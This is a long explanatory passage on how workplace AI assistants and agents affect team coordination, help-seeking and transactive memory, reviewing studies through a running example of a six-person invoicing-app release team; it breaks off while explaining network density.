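# How workplace AI affects communication and coordination in teams

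## How teams coordinate and where AI enters

People who work in a team spend part of every day finding out what their colleagues are doing, what they know and what they need. Some of this happens in meetings and written plans, but much of it happens through informal communication, meaning unscheduled exchanges such as a quick question, a passing remark or a chat before a call begins. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, AI systems have become part of these exchanges. Most are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that write text in reply to a request. Office workers ask them questions they once asked a colleague, use them to draft and shorten messages, and in some companies share a team chat with one. In 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that three in ten US employees were using AI for their job at least a few times a week (cited in Chow, Deng and colleagues,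 2026, *AI-Induced Social Erosion*). This figure covers every kind of work, so the share among office workers is probably higher.

Researchers disagree about how workplace AI affects teamwork, partly over the facts and partly over what a team needs in order to work together at all. Organisation theorists, psychologists and language researchers had learned a good deal about the second question before people had chatbots.

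### Why dependent tasks create extra work

Coordination means fitting together the work of people whose tasks depend on one another. Kim and Robert (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Coordination*, give the example of a company that invites the public to send in ideas for a new product and then holds a vote. The contributors hardly depend on each other, so there is little to coordinate. If the company asks the same crowd for a single marketing plan, the contributors have to agree on who writes what and how to join the parts.

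Suppose six people are preparing a new release of an invoicing app. The release is due on Thursday and will let customers pay a bill in instalments. The product manager decides what goes into it. A designer draws the screens and an app developer builds them. A payments developer writes the code that charges the customer's card. A tester looks for faults. A support writer prepares the help pages and answers customers' questions.

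The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in 1967, and Andrew Van de Ven and his colleagues added a fourth in 1976. *Coordination*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry by Rice, Zackrison and Seibold, lists them from the simplest to the most complex. Interdependence is pooled when people contribute to the whole without relying on each other's work, as when the two developers fix small, unrelated faults from a backlog. It is sequential when one person cannot start until another has finished, as when the tester has to wait for a working instalment screen. It is reciprocal when the work goes back and forth. For example, the designer's layout has a field that the payments code cannot fill, so he redraws the layout, and the payments developer then changes her code to fit. In team interdependence, everyone works on the same thing at the same time, as when all six join a call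 in the hour after launch to watch the first payments go through.

Interdependence creates work because it brings uncertainty. People may give the same word different meanings, and they may not know who is responsible for what, or when. Rice and colleagues point to the early railways, which could not run trains over long distances without standard time zones, timetables and a way to track wagons. Sometimes people do not see that a dependency exists. For example, the payments developer decides that the app will retry a failed card after three days. This makes the support writer's help page wrong, but she does not know about the decision, so she has no reason to ask about it.

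Rice and colleagues also warn against measuring coordination by its results, since a team can coordinate well and still ship something no customer wants. Better signs are that people get information in time, settle differences quickly, and avoid duplicating work or getting in each other's way. Similarly, if AI helps each of the six produce more in a day, that alone is no evidence that they coordinate better.

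### Explicit and implicit coordination

Teams manage these dependencies partly by talking and planning and partly by anticipating one another. *Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011) reviews research on both. In explicit coordination, team members manage their dependencies deliberately. They use plans, schedules and manuals for what is stable and predictable, and they communicate about the rest in formal meetings or hallway conversations. In the release team, explicit coordination includes the Monday meeting, the app developer's handover note to the tester and the payments developer's message that the bank's test service is down.

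Implicit coordination happens when people anticipate what a colleague or the task will need and adjust without a request or a plan. The app developer knows that the tester always starts with the oldest phone, so he fixes the layout for old phones first. The tester notices that the support writer has more customer questions than she can answer, and sends her the screenshots she will need for the help page. Rico and colleagues count offering information unasked as implicit coordination, even though it involves a message. They also include stepping in to help, monitoring colleagues' progress, and adapting to what colleagues are likely to do next.

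Once a team can coordinate by anticipation, its members have more attention free for the task, but this is not always the better way to coordinate. Rico and colleagues expect teams to rely on explicit coordination before and after a piece of work, and on implicit coordination during it, as long as conditions hold and the plan is still useful. When something unexpected happens, the balance should shift toward explicit coordination. In the studies they cite of emergency crews, police and pilots, teams that responded to a surprise by talking more did better than teams that kept relying on anticipation. Rico and colleagues also predict that teams with long experience together will anticipate well but review their own work badly, because of complacency or settled prejudices about who contributes what.

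AI can produce material for explicit coordination, such as plans, minutes and reminders. Its effect on implicit coordination is harder to observe because when team members anticipate each other's needs, they don't have to ask questions that would otherwise appear in a chat log.

### Common ground

Both kinds of coordination rest on what people can take for granted about each other. In the standard account of conversation, by the psychologists of language Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, common ground is what the people in a conversation know and know that they all know. If the product manager and the tester have each heard that the launch has moved to Friday, but neither knows that the other has heard, the new date is not yet common ground and they cannot plan around it together.

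In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which people add to their common ground, and they divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, someone puts forward an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. The utterance alone doesn't establish understanding, because the listener may not have noticed it, may not have heard it properly, or may have heard it and missed the meaning.

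The product manager writes in the team channel, "Text freeze on Wednesday." The designer answers with a thumbs-up, which shows that he saw the message but perhaps not that he understood it. The support writer replies that in that case she will send the button labels for translation on Wednesday night. Her reply is much better evidence of understanding, because it makes sense only if she has understood the message. The app developer writes that this is fine and his code is nearly finished. Because he replied in his own words, the product manager can tell that he has mistaken a freeze on wording for a freeze on code, and she can correct him in one line.

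Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to keep their combined effort low. Speakers prefer to correct their own slips, which usually takes fewer turns than leaving it to the listener. But when finding the right wording alone would take too much effort, they say something roughly and ask the other person to confirm it or fill in the missing word. How well this works depends on the medium. Face to face, people share a place, see and hear each other, and can respond at once. Email has none of these features, though the writer can revise a message before sending it and the reader can reread it. The sender has to formulate and produce the message, while the addressee has to take it in and understand it, often without the context. Clark and Brennan were writing in the age of the fax and the answering machine, but their analysis still applies. An AI that drafts a message reduces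 the effort of formulating it for the sender, but may increase or reduce the effort of understanding it for the reader.

### Transactive memory and shared mental models

A team that stays together for months also needs some way of remembering. Transactive memory is a team's shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets members specialise and still find each other's expertise. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the idea in 1985 to describe how couples divide up remembering, and researchers have since studied it in groups such as air traffic controllers and anaesthesia teams.

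Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, consider "who knows what" too thin a summary. Team members must also know different things and have working habits for taking in, storing and retrieving information through one another. In the release team, the support writer is the first to see a notice from the bank about storing card details, and forwards it to the payments developer without reading to the end, because such rules are the payments developer's area. Only the payments developer learns the rule, but six people can use it because they know whom to ask, as the app developer does when the rule is needed three weeks later.

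Researchers usually recognise transactive memory by three features. Specialisation means members hold different knowledge. For example, the payments developer knows the bank's rules, and the support writer knows which customers complained last time. Credibility means they trust each other's knowledge enough to act on it, so the app developer builds on the payments developer's answer without checking it. Coordination, in this narrower sense, means they combine what they know without confusion or repeated explanation.

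Many writers treat specialisation, credibility and coordination as the parts of transactive memory. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes these as its core dimensions. Lewis and Herndon argue instead that the parts are the organised store of knowledge and the processes that use it. They treat specialisation, credibility and coordination as outward signs, from which an observer can infer that the system exists only when all three appear together. Smooth coordination by itself might come from a strict schedule or a clear hierarchy. This distinction affects how to read research on AI, because a survey in which workers report that coordination has improved does not establish that they still know where their colleagues' expertise lies.

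Transactive memory can go out of date. Lewis and Herndon describe a laboratory study in which groups lost a member and received a new one. The groups tended to keep the old division of knowledge, and their performance on an assembly task suffered. When the experimenters coached such groups to stop and reflect on what each member knew, the problem disappeared. Ordinary teams mostly update their transactive memory in passing. Annunziata and colleagues stress that, according to the theory, repeated exchanges between members keep it current. When the app developer asks the payments developer about the bank's rule, he learns the rule and confirms that she is the person who knows it, and she learns that he was about to build something that depends on it.

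A shared mental model is the team members' matching picture of the task, the plan and each other's roles. Its value comes from this common knowledge, whereas transactive memory is valuable because members know different things. Rico and colleagues distinguish the stable part of the shared knowledge, such as roles and usual strategies, from the team's understanding of its current situation, which members build up as they go. For example, all six people in the release team assume that nobody adds a feature once testing has begun, and that a payment fault takes priority over any layout fault. When the tester reports on Wednesday that the app may charge some customers twice, the payments developer drops what she is doing, the designer stops asking for the tester's time, and the support writer holds back the release notes, without anyone calling a meeting.

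The picture has to be accurate as well as shared. If all six wrongly believe that the double charge affects only test accounts, they will coordinate smoothly and launch on Thursday despite the problem.

### What a coordination mechanism has to supply

In 2009 the organisation scholars Gerardo Okhuysen and Beth Bechky combined much of this research into a framework, which Kim and Robert summarise. The framework divides the means of coordination into plans and rules, objects and representations, roles, routines, and physical proximity. According to the framework, these means work by creating one or more of three conditions. Accountability means that people know who is responsible for which task. Predictability means that they know what will happen next and roughly when. Common understanding means that they share a view of the task and how their own part fits into it.

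The release team gets accountability from a checklist with a name beside every item. It gets predictability from the order of the checklist and from everyone's habit of finishing new code by Tuesday. Common understanding comes partly from the designer's drawings, which the team uses to settle arguments about what an instalment screen is, and partly from having talked about what "finished" means. A team can meet the same condition in quite different ways. For example, the tester may learn from an online board that the payments code will be late, or may work it out from seeing the payments developer still at her desk at seven.

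The framework applies to any kind of tool, so it is convenient for assessing AI. One can ask whether an AI-written summary gives its readers a shared understanding or only the same text, and who is accountable for a task that an AI has taken on.

### Three places where AI enters the team

The least visible place is the private assistant, an AI that one worker uses in a conversation colleagues cannot see. On Tuesday evening the app developer is unsure what the screen should show when a card fails. He could ask the payments developer. That would be help-seeking, which means approaching a colleague for information, feedback or assistance with a task. Chow and colleagues describe the dilemma that people face at such moments: help is useful, but asking for it means admitting that one does not know, takes up someone else's time and can leave a feeling of debt. A private request to an AI exposes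 nothing to a colleague and creates no favour to return. The app developer asks the AI, gets a sensible answer about how payment apps usually handle failed cards, and carries on. The payments developer never learns that he had the question. (The same software can also serve as a shared assistant, in a channel or document where the whole team sees the requests and the answers.)

AI also writes and summarises messages between colleagues. The support writer gives an AI her rough notes and gets back a polished announcement. The product manager comes back from a day off and reads an AI summary of the team channel instead of its 140 messages. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this kind of use as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's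 goals. Cases differ in how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to an entire message, and in how far it acts without supervision. They also differ in what the AI optimises for, in the medium, and in whether it works for the sender or the receiver.

When Hancock and colleagues wrote, the everyday examples were autocorrection and the short replies that Gmail offered under an email, and most tools served the sender. They expected AI to write whole messages and receivers to use it too, and both have happened. But their definition doesn't cover all present uses. They deliberately left out software that represents no particular person, such as Siri, because they were interested in communication between people. This excludes the app developer's private assistant and the newest use of AI, as a team member that takes part in the team's conversation or task and may act without being asked.

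*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Google researchers call Team Agent. More than 20 teams in a large technology company added it to their group chats and documents. It has its own account, a memory specific to each team, and whatever file access the team grants it. People can tag it to find out, for instance, what they missed while they were away. It can also act unprompted by filing a bug report about a fault it detects from the chat, scheduling a meeting that the discussion seems to call for, or suggesting that two people take a digression elsewhere. In the release team, such an agent might read the tester's remark about double charges and open a ticket before the payments developer has seen it.

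Such a system blurs the distinction that Hancock and colleagues drew. If the product manager tells the agent to remind the designer about the icons, the reminder is in some sense hers, although it arrives under the agent's name. If the agent sends the reminder on its own initiative, it represents nobody, but it still changes the communication between two colleagues. The word "teammate" also needs care. Hughes and Habli, whose review Qadri and colleagues discuss, examined 53 experimental studies of teams of humans and AI. Nearly half of that work involved one person and one AI taking turns, with the person always starting. The reviewers regard an AI in that role as an assistant. Findings from such pairs may not apply to six people and an agent in one channel.

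Researchers hold three competing views of how AI affects such a team. The first is that AI replaces some of the contact through which colleagues keep track of each other. The second is that AI handles routine questions and paperwork, which frees colleagues to work together. The third is that the effect depends on how a company sets up the AI, including who can see the requests and what the AI may do without being asked.

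## The view that AI displaces the contact teams depend on

People who hold this view worry that good answers from a private assistant leave colleagues with fewer reasons to approach each other, so the team loses other things that used to come with a colleague's reply.

Retkowsky, Hafermalz and Huysman, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, made an early version of this argument in 2024. They described how employees took ChatGPT from private experiments into their everyday work, and warned that this threatened the knowledge ties between colleagues. Late that year, the organisation scholar Marleen Huysman told Linse, in *AI is not just a hype*, that people used to take their questions to a colleague and now take them to ChatGPT. She expected that if the exchanges that build trust disappear, companies would end up with "isolated employees trying to solve everything on their own". In *AI Reshaping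 Work Practices*, the slides for a 2025 lecture, she asked whether the future of work is a "collection of one-man bands".

Huysman thinks companies can avoid this outcome. In *Generative AI and the social fabric of organizations* (2025), Mousavi Baygi and Huysman expect the damage when a company lets AI use spread unmanaged. They think AI can strengthen the same ties if the company deliberately fits it into the everyday routes on which employees meet.

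Practitioners have reached this view independently. In April 2026 Hudetz and Olive, in *The “Bug-Free” Workforce*, reported increasingly hearing people in the software industry say, "Now I don't have to bug [someone]." Product managers no longer bug designers for a mock-up, because an AI produces an acceptable one. Engineers no longer bug the accessibility team, because a scanner finds the faults. Hudetz and Olive accept that the relief is real, but they worry about losing the quick question that reveals a basic misunderstanding, or the accessibility review that turns into mentoring.

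### From the cost of asking to the loss for the team

The argument starts with the drawbacks of asking for help, which can keep the app developer from writing to a colleague. Researchers use the term "help-seeker's dilemma" for weighing these drawbacks against the benefit of help. In their review of the research, Chow and colleagues attribute the drawbacks mostly to self-presentation. Someone who asks may look less competent, and differences in rank complicate this further.

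Two older studies in their review suggest that people respond to these drawbacks. In 2007 Dean Cleavenger and his colleagues found that a workplace's norms about helping had more influence on whether people asked for help than the nature of the task or their self-esteem did. In 2015 Cleavenger and Timothy Munyon found that employees sought help sooner when a computer system gave them more anonymity. A private AI assistant goes further, since no colleague is involved. Chow and colleagues also cite research by Zhai and Qu, who found that people felt more autonomous and less indebted when they took a problem to an AI instead of a colleague, which led them to seek more help from AI afterwards.

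So people ask their colleagues less, which may make them even less likely to ask later. *A relational view of information seeking and learning in social networks* models the chance that one person asks another as depending on knowing what the other knows, valuing it, being able to reach the other person in time, and how burdensome asking seems. The first two come largely from earlier contact. If the app developer in the release team stops asking the payments developer about small things, he gradually learns less about what she knows, and the team's transactive memory goes out of date. He is then less likely to think of her when a large problem comes up.

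On this view, AI also weakens trust, because colleagues learn about a person from the questions they ask. *Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations*, by Norkin and Kirchner, draws on 2025 interviews with nine managers whose teams used AI. Several saw questions as a sign of careful work. One said that questions from team members indicate to her that "they have a plan in their head". She would lose that evidence if they took their questions to a private assistant. But she also said that her weaker performers hardly ask her anything, and that she would not expect them to question an AI either. On her team, the people who ask colleagues questions seem to be the same people who question an AI, which does not fit neatly with the idea that one replaces the other. The sample was small and the managers volunteered through LinkedIn, so the interviews can only illustrate how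 trust forms.

### One question asked two ways

Suppose first that the app developer sends the payments developer his Tuesday evening question about what the screen should show when a card fails. She replies that it should tell customers the app will try the card again in three days. He did not know about the retry, and asks what happens if the customer has paid with another card by then. She had not thought of that, and realizes the app would charge the customer twice. They agree that the screen needs a way to cancel the retry. She reads his draft wording, says it is fine, and tells him to let the support writer know, because the help page will have to change.

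Now suppose he asks a private assistant instead. It suggests a message telling the customer that the card was declined and inviting them to try another. This is sensible advice for payment apps in general, and he uses it. But he doesn't know about the retry, and the assistant has no information about it. A customer who follows the message pays with a second card, and three days later the app charges the first card as well.

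*More Than an Answer*, a study of how people get usable knowledge from each other, lists five things these exchanges can provide: solutions, referrals to other people or sources, a reformulated problem, validation of one's own thinking, and legitimation, which here means being able to say that the right person agrees. The table also covers effects on what the team knows about itself.

| What remains afterwards | He asked the payments developer | He asked a private assistant |
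|---|---|---|
| Solution | Wording that fits this app, and news of the retry | Wording that fits most payment apps |
| Referral | He knows he has to tell the support writer | At best, a pointer to public documentation |
| Reformulated problem | Whether customers can cancel the retry | Possible, but only from what he typed in |
| Validation and legitimation | She approves the draft, and he can tell the product manager so | The assistant may approve the draft, but that carries little weight with the team |
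| Who knows what | He has confirmed that failed payments are her area, and she knows he is building this screen | Nothing changes |
| Relationship | A small debt, and a sign that he thinks ahead | Nothing changes |
| Cost | An interruption to her evening and a slight risk to his pride | A minute of his time |

The example favours the displacement view because the payments developer happened to know something that he needed and did not know existed. If he had asked her how to centre a button, the middle column would list little more than an answer and a drawback. The argument depends on how many small questions are like the one about failed cards, and neither person can tell in advance which ones are.

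### An experiment on asking for help

In an experiment published in November 2026, Chow and colleagues tested one part of the argument, the claim that people who use AI become less inclined to turn to a colleague. They asked 248 knowledge workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. The imaginary colleagues were peers they had an established working relationship with. Each participant read about ten scenarios in which they had just worked on some part of the job, then rated how they would deal with a named colleague.

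The 36 scenarios covered four kinds of task: getting reassurance about one's own view, brainstorming, having a draft checked, and searching for information. Each task appeared in one scenario without AI and eight with it. The eight varied in whether the AI assisted or did the whole task, whether it had only general knowledge or also had access to the company's documents and messages, and whether the participant used it privately or in a workspace that colleagues could see.

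This produced 2,444 scenario ratings on five-point scales. The help-seeking score averaged ratings of three statements, on whether the participant would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback. The connection score averaged ratings of two, on feeling comfortable involving the colleague and on preferring to work without them (reversed). Chow and colleagues dropped a third connection statement, about expressing frustration to the colleague, because the answers were not very consistent with those to the other two.

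When the scenario included AI, help-seeking was 0.24 points lower on average and connection was 0.25 points lower. Both differences are statistically clear but modest. On average, participants still leaned towards asking for help, even with information search, the task for which they were least inclined to involve anyone. The overall help-seeking average for that task was 3.62, well above the midpoint of the scale.

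The fall in help-seeking was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a draft (0.26). The differences for reassurance (0.17) and information search (0.12) were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' comments suggest why they still sought reassurance from colleagues. One wrote that a colleague who had been through the same project could offer context and peer validation that an AI could not fully replicate. Another expected better brainstorming results from the AI than from coworkers.

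A case in Huysman's lecture shows how this might look in practice. About ten clients, designers and producers at a television company she calls Broadcast.com shared the work of designing promotional material. After the department adopted the image generator Midjourney, one person working alone made all the creative decisions at the concept stage, and the production staff were left to recreate the generated image. This is only one case, but the discussion that disappeared had shaped the work.

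Two of the differences in use had little effect on help-seeking. Whether the AI assisted or did the whole task changed the score by 0.04 points, and access to company documents changed it by 0.03. Neither change was significant. The second result is surprising if AI displaces colleagues by supplying what they know, because access to the team's files should then make it displace them more. Chow and colleagues suggest that the first result may have occurred because, once people feel they have had enough help, it makes little difference how they got it. This could also explain the second result. Access to company documents slightly lowered connection for information search and slightly raised it for checking a draft, but Chow and colleagues treat these results as tentative.

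Private use made the largest difference. When participants imagined using the AI privately, they scored 0.31 points lower on help-seeking and 0.34 lower on connection than when colleagues could see the exchange. Since the AI scenarios were split evenly between the two, a rough calculation puts help-seeking about 0.39 points below the no-AI level for private use and only about 0.09 below it for visible use. If that is right, most of the average fall came from the private assistant, as the displacement argument would predict. (The result also makes visible use an obvious candidate for a remedy.)

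Chow and colleagues also conclude that non-managers' relationships are more vulnerable to AI than managers' are. Junior staff scored 0.50 points lower than managers on help-seeking, and senior staff 0.41 points lower. This conclusion is less convincing, because only 21 participants were managers and the comparison used only the scenarios with AI. Non-managers may be less inclined to ask for feedback whether or not they use AI.

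The experiment has broader limits too. Participants said what they would do in scenarios with a fictional colleague, and people who say they would ask a colleague may not do so under a deadline. Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week, and excluded those who distrusted it. These are the workers the argument is about, but the result may overstate the effect on an average office. The first scenario was always one without AI, and scores drifted down very slightly over the ten scenarios, although the analysis adjusted for this. The experiment also measured only people's inclination to involve a colleague, not what team members know about their team or how far they trust one another, so the last step of the argument needs other evidence.

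### What people in software teams report

Software developers took up AI early and work closely together, so researchers have often studied them to see whether the pattern appears in real teams. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 software professionals in February 2026. The participants came from one team in each of four companies and included interns, engineers, testers and a project manager.

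Several workers described the loss of contact that the displacement argument predicts. An intern said they now ask the AI "instead of asking my colleagues for advice" and work mostly alone. A test team lead with 14 years' experience remembered people learning by sharing their experiences with code, but no longer sees much of that. A technical lead on the same team said they felt isolated from colleagues because so much of the work went through AI.

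Other evidence from the same team points the other way. One engineer described group discussions in which somebody asks the others to wait and opens a ChatGPT conversation so that everyone can see its suggestions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this a new form of collaboration, in which developers, colleagues and an AI reason together. The engineer and the test lead could both be right if the team now has fewer one-to-one exchanges but still uses AI in its group discussions. Ribeiro and colleagues cannot confirm this, because they interviewed people individually and did not watch them work. They recruited mostly through their own professional networks in a single country, and they present the study as preliminary.

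Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published similar accounts in December 2025 from interviews with 53 of its own engineers and researchers. They now took questions to Claude first that they had once taken to colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed, however, said their team collaborated the same way as before. Anthropic sells Claude, so one would not expect it to exaggerate the harm, but its staff use Claude unusually heavily, so the interviews may show habits that most offices do not have.

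The argument has a gap, because someone can take most of their questions to an AI and still ask colleagues as many as before. In these interviews, one employee reported asking far more questions than before and taking 80 to 90% of them to Claude. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty, of which forty go to Claude. Colleagues still get ten, and the other forty are questions the person would otherwise have dropped, guessed at or looked up. Counting the questions put to an AI is therefore not enough to tell how many a team has lost, since that depends on what people would have done without it.

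Some people do report asking an AI instead of a teammate. *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration* (Salomon, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found that students on software teams often consulted an AI before their teammates, which reduced direct collaboration. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* summarises a later study by Salomon and others, which surveyed 131 working developers. Of these, 51% said they now ask an AI for technical help they once would have asked a person for. 62% found it easier to ask an AI because they did not have to fear embarrassment, which may partly explain the switch.

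### Whether the lost questions were only interruptions

Critics of the displacement argument reply that many of these questions were unwanted interruptions. The person who answers has to stop, work out what the question is about and then return to their own task. Chow and colleagues mention research on "collaborative overload", the exhaustion of people who are asked for help too often. One intern interviewed by Ribeiro and colleagues saw taking basic questions to an AI as a kindness to more experienced colleagues, because it frees their time and energy.

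For some questions, a team clearly loses little when someone asks an AI instead of a colleague. Looking up a command or a date format teaches people almost nothing about their team, and a colleague who has to answer the same question for the third time is unlikely to feel closer to the person asking. The questions people still bring to colleagues may also get better. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, quotes one who found discussions with colleagues more effective after exploring an unfamiliar topic with an AI first.

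But Chow and colleagues found the smallest fall in help-seeking for information search, where the fall should have been largest if AI mainly removed look-up questions. Participants were already reluctant to bother a colleague with such questions, so AI had less to displace. The fall was concentrated in brainstorming and in having a draft checked, where a colleague contributes judgement and learns something about the work. This counts against the idea that only trivial questions are disappearing, but it isn't decisive, because the help-seeking score was based on questions about a colleague's feedback, which suits a draft better than a fact.

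The survey of working developers also fits poorly with the reply. Half of them now took technical questions to an AI, but only 28% agreed that interruptions had become less frequent, and 32% disagreed. Perhaps most interruptions come from meetings, messages and urgent faults, which AI doesn't reduce. Or the questions that developers now take to AI may have reached colleagues at convenient moments before, and so didn't feel like interruptions. But developers whose teams had built AI fully into their work were more likely to report fewer interruptions, so other teams may see a similar drop later.

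The people interrupted may not have been glad to be rid of the questions either. The senior engineer at Anthropic missed them, and the manager who reads questions as a sign of planning presumably wants to keep hearing them. Some of the benefit also goes to people who neither ask nor answer the question. In the release team, the support writer learns from the question about failed cards that her help page is wrong. Two people deciding whether a question is worth an interruption are unlikely to take her into account.

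The reply is strongest when people can sort their questions well, sending the routine ones to an AI and the rest to each other. Many developers in the survey seem to try. Of the 131, 65% went to colleagues to clarify business logic or requirements, and 50% to find out how the team had done something before. But to sort a question, the asker has to recognise which kind it is. The question of what a screen should show when a card fails looks like a technical one with a standard answer, and the app developer would have had no reason to think otherwise until the payments developer mentioned the retry.

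## The view that AI frees people to work together

People who think AI frees colleagues to work together give more weight to the payments developer's evening than to what the release team learns from the question about failed cards, which matters most to those who hold the displacement view. They think many office workers already receive more requests than they can answer well. If AI takes over routine questions and paperwork, they argue, colleagues will have more time for each other and better reasons to talk.

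### More requests than people can answer

The argument that people are overloaded with collaboration predates chatbots. *Collaborative Overload* (Cross, Rebele and Grant, 2016) reported that the time managers and employees spend on collaboration had grown by 50% or more over two decades, and that meetings, phone calls and email took up around 80% of the working week at many companies.

The load is also uneven. In most of the 300-odd organisations Cross and colleagues had studied, 3% to 5% of employees provided 20% to 35% of the collaboration that added value. Colleagues learn who is able and willing to help and keep going back to them, until work stalls whenever one of these people is busy. Data on business-unit leaders from 20 organisations suggest that this demand also harms the helpers, since the leaders whom colleagues considered the best sources of information, and wanted more access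 to, were the least engaged and the least satisfied with their careers. Cross and colleagues don't explain how they decided which collaboration added value, so the percentages are best read as rough.

In 2016, Cross and colleagues pointed out that people can share information and contacts without losing them, but have limited time and energy. Yet people often ask for a colleague's time when information would do, and an exchange that needed five minutes becomes a half-hour meeting. Cross and colleagues advised people to look in reports and knowledge libraries first. An AI that can search a company's documents makes this much easier.

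At one large technology company, 60% of the employees studied wanted to spend less time on ad hoc requests, and 40% wanted more time for training, coaching and mentoring. Once their work shifted towards coaching and mentoring, they were less prone to stress and disengagement. This directly answers the worry that AI will end mentoring. Suppose the support writer asks the payments developer four times a week what a bank's error code means. If an AI answers those questions, the payments developer may have an hour to go through the retry code with the app developer.

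### What AI could change between colleagues

The most obvious benefit would be saved time. Before each release, the support writer turns the same notes into a help page, a customer email and a post for the company's website. If an AI does the rewriting in ten minutes, she can spend the rest of the hour trying out the instalment screen with the tester.

Some survey data fit this view. The architecture and design firm Gensler (2026) surveyed more than 16,400 office workers in 16 countries and compared the 30% who regularly use AI both at work and privately with the 36% who rarely or never use it. The regular users spent less of their working week alone (37% against 42%) and more of it learning (12% against 8%) and socialising (11% against 9%). They also reported better relationships with their teams.

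But the extra learning and socialising account for the whole difference. The rest of the week, which includes all joint work, takes up about 40% of heavy users' time and 41% of the others', so the survey does not show that people who use AI work together more. It also does not show that AI caused the differences. Gensler's *The Human Side of AI* reports that more than half of the heavy users were under 40 and nearly a third were managers, who tend to spend much of their time with other people regardless of AI. The heavy users were also three times as likely to see their employer as one of the most innovative. Gensler designs offices, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI use is associated with more contact between people.

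People may not give the time they save with AI to their colleagues. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) describe eight months at a US technology company of about 200 people, where they observed staff two days a week and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees mostly filled the time they saved with more work. They took on tasks they would once have handed to somebody else or never started, and wrote prompts over lunch and during meetings. "You just work the same amount or even more," one engineer said. Others may turn to colleagues because they are lonely. Chow and colleagues cite research that linked frequent AI use at work to loneliness and to a stronger need for company, which led people to help their colleagues more.

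AI may also make a person's knowledge easier to use, so that more colleagues seek it out. The payments developer has three years of correspondence with the bank. Answering a question about it used to take an afternoon of searching, so colleagues learned not to ask. With an AI that searches the correspondence, she finds the right letter while the designer is still on the phone. She can also add information the letter doesn't contain, such as which rules the bank enforces. The designer gets a better answer than either she or the AI could have given alone, and he is likely to ask her again.

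Employers don't seem to expect AI to free people to work together. *Skill Deprioritization* (2026) found that soon after generative AI became widely available, firms began asking for fewer of the organising skills that it might cover. If they had expected AI to make people more valuable to each other as sources and go-betweens, they might have asked for more. The paper stresses that this pattern is only an early sign of what firms expected. It does not show how work inside them has changed.

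AI may also translate between specialists. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes semantic boundaries, where people from different fields attach different meanings to the same concept. For example, a payments developer might call a payment "settled" when the bank has transferred the money, while a support writer calls it settled when the customer has stopped complaining. An AI that can recognize both usages can point out the difference before it causes trouble.

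At a pragmatic boundary, people understand each other but want different things. The designer wants customers to be able to cancel a retry with one tap, and the payments developer wants a confirmation step because mistaken cancellations cost money. An AI can explain each position to the other person, but the two still have to reach a decision. Teams often settle such disagreements with the help of a boundary object, which each specialism can read in its own way and still use to coordinate. The designer's drawing of the screen is one example, and an AI could help the payments developer mark it up in terms the designer understands. In the Procter & Gamble experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, people working with AI produced solutions that were more balanced across specialisms. However, if the AI explains the bank's rules well enough, the designer may decide that he doesn't need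 to speak to the payments developer at all.

Finally, somebody has to check the work AI produces. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, points out that AI output is easy to reuse, but it is often unclear whether it is correct and who is responsible for it. People spend less time writing the first draft and more time checking it, which changes what they have to agree on, document and justify. According to *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), workers can verify AI output only within their own area of expertise. So if the app developer lets an AI write the code that cancels a retry, he needs the payments developer to tell him whether it is right. Previously, she would have written that code alone, and they might not have discussed it.

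*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes et al., 2026) reports signs of such a shift in three software teams at a large consulting firm, studied over about 13 months. After the teams adopted AI tools, their performance and perceived efficiency rose, while the number of code changes and lines of code stayed flat. The qualitative evidence suggested that collaboration had moved from writing code together to reviewing and integrating it. Reviewers still collaborate, but they join after the author or the AI has made most of the choices.

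### An experiment with 316 employees

The best evidence for this view comes from inside a company. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, ran a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an AI assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months the researchers compared how the two groups' places in the firm's networks had changed. (A collaboration network is a map of who works or exchanges knowledge with whom.)

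HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* summarises the first version of the working paper. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. Employees could ask it about customer histories, product specifications, past communications and procedures. More than 95% of the employees answered the surveys. The researchers measured each person's degree centrality, or number of connections, in two networks, one for collaboration and one for sharing knowledge.

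To make such a count in the release team, each of the six people might name the colleagues they go to for knowledge. The tester, the app developer and the support writer all name the payments developer, and she names the designer and the tester. She has three incoming links and two outgoing links, so her degree centrality is five. Density is the share of possible links in the whole network that exist. Each of the six people can name five others, so 30 links are possible, and if they report 12, the density is 40%.

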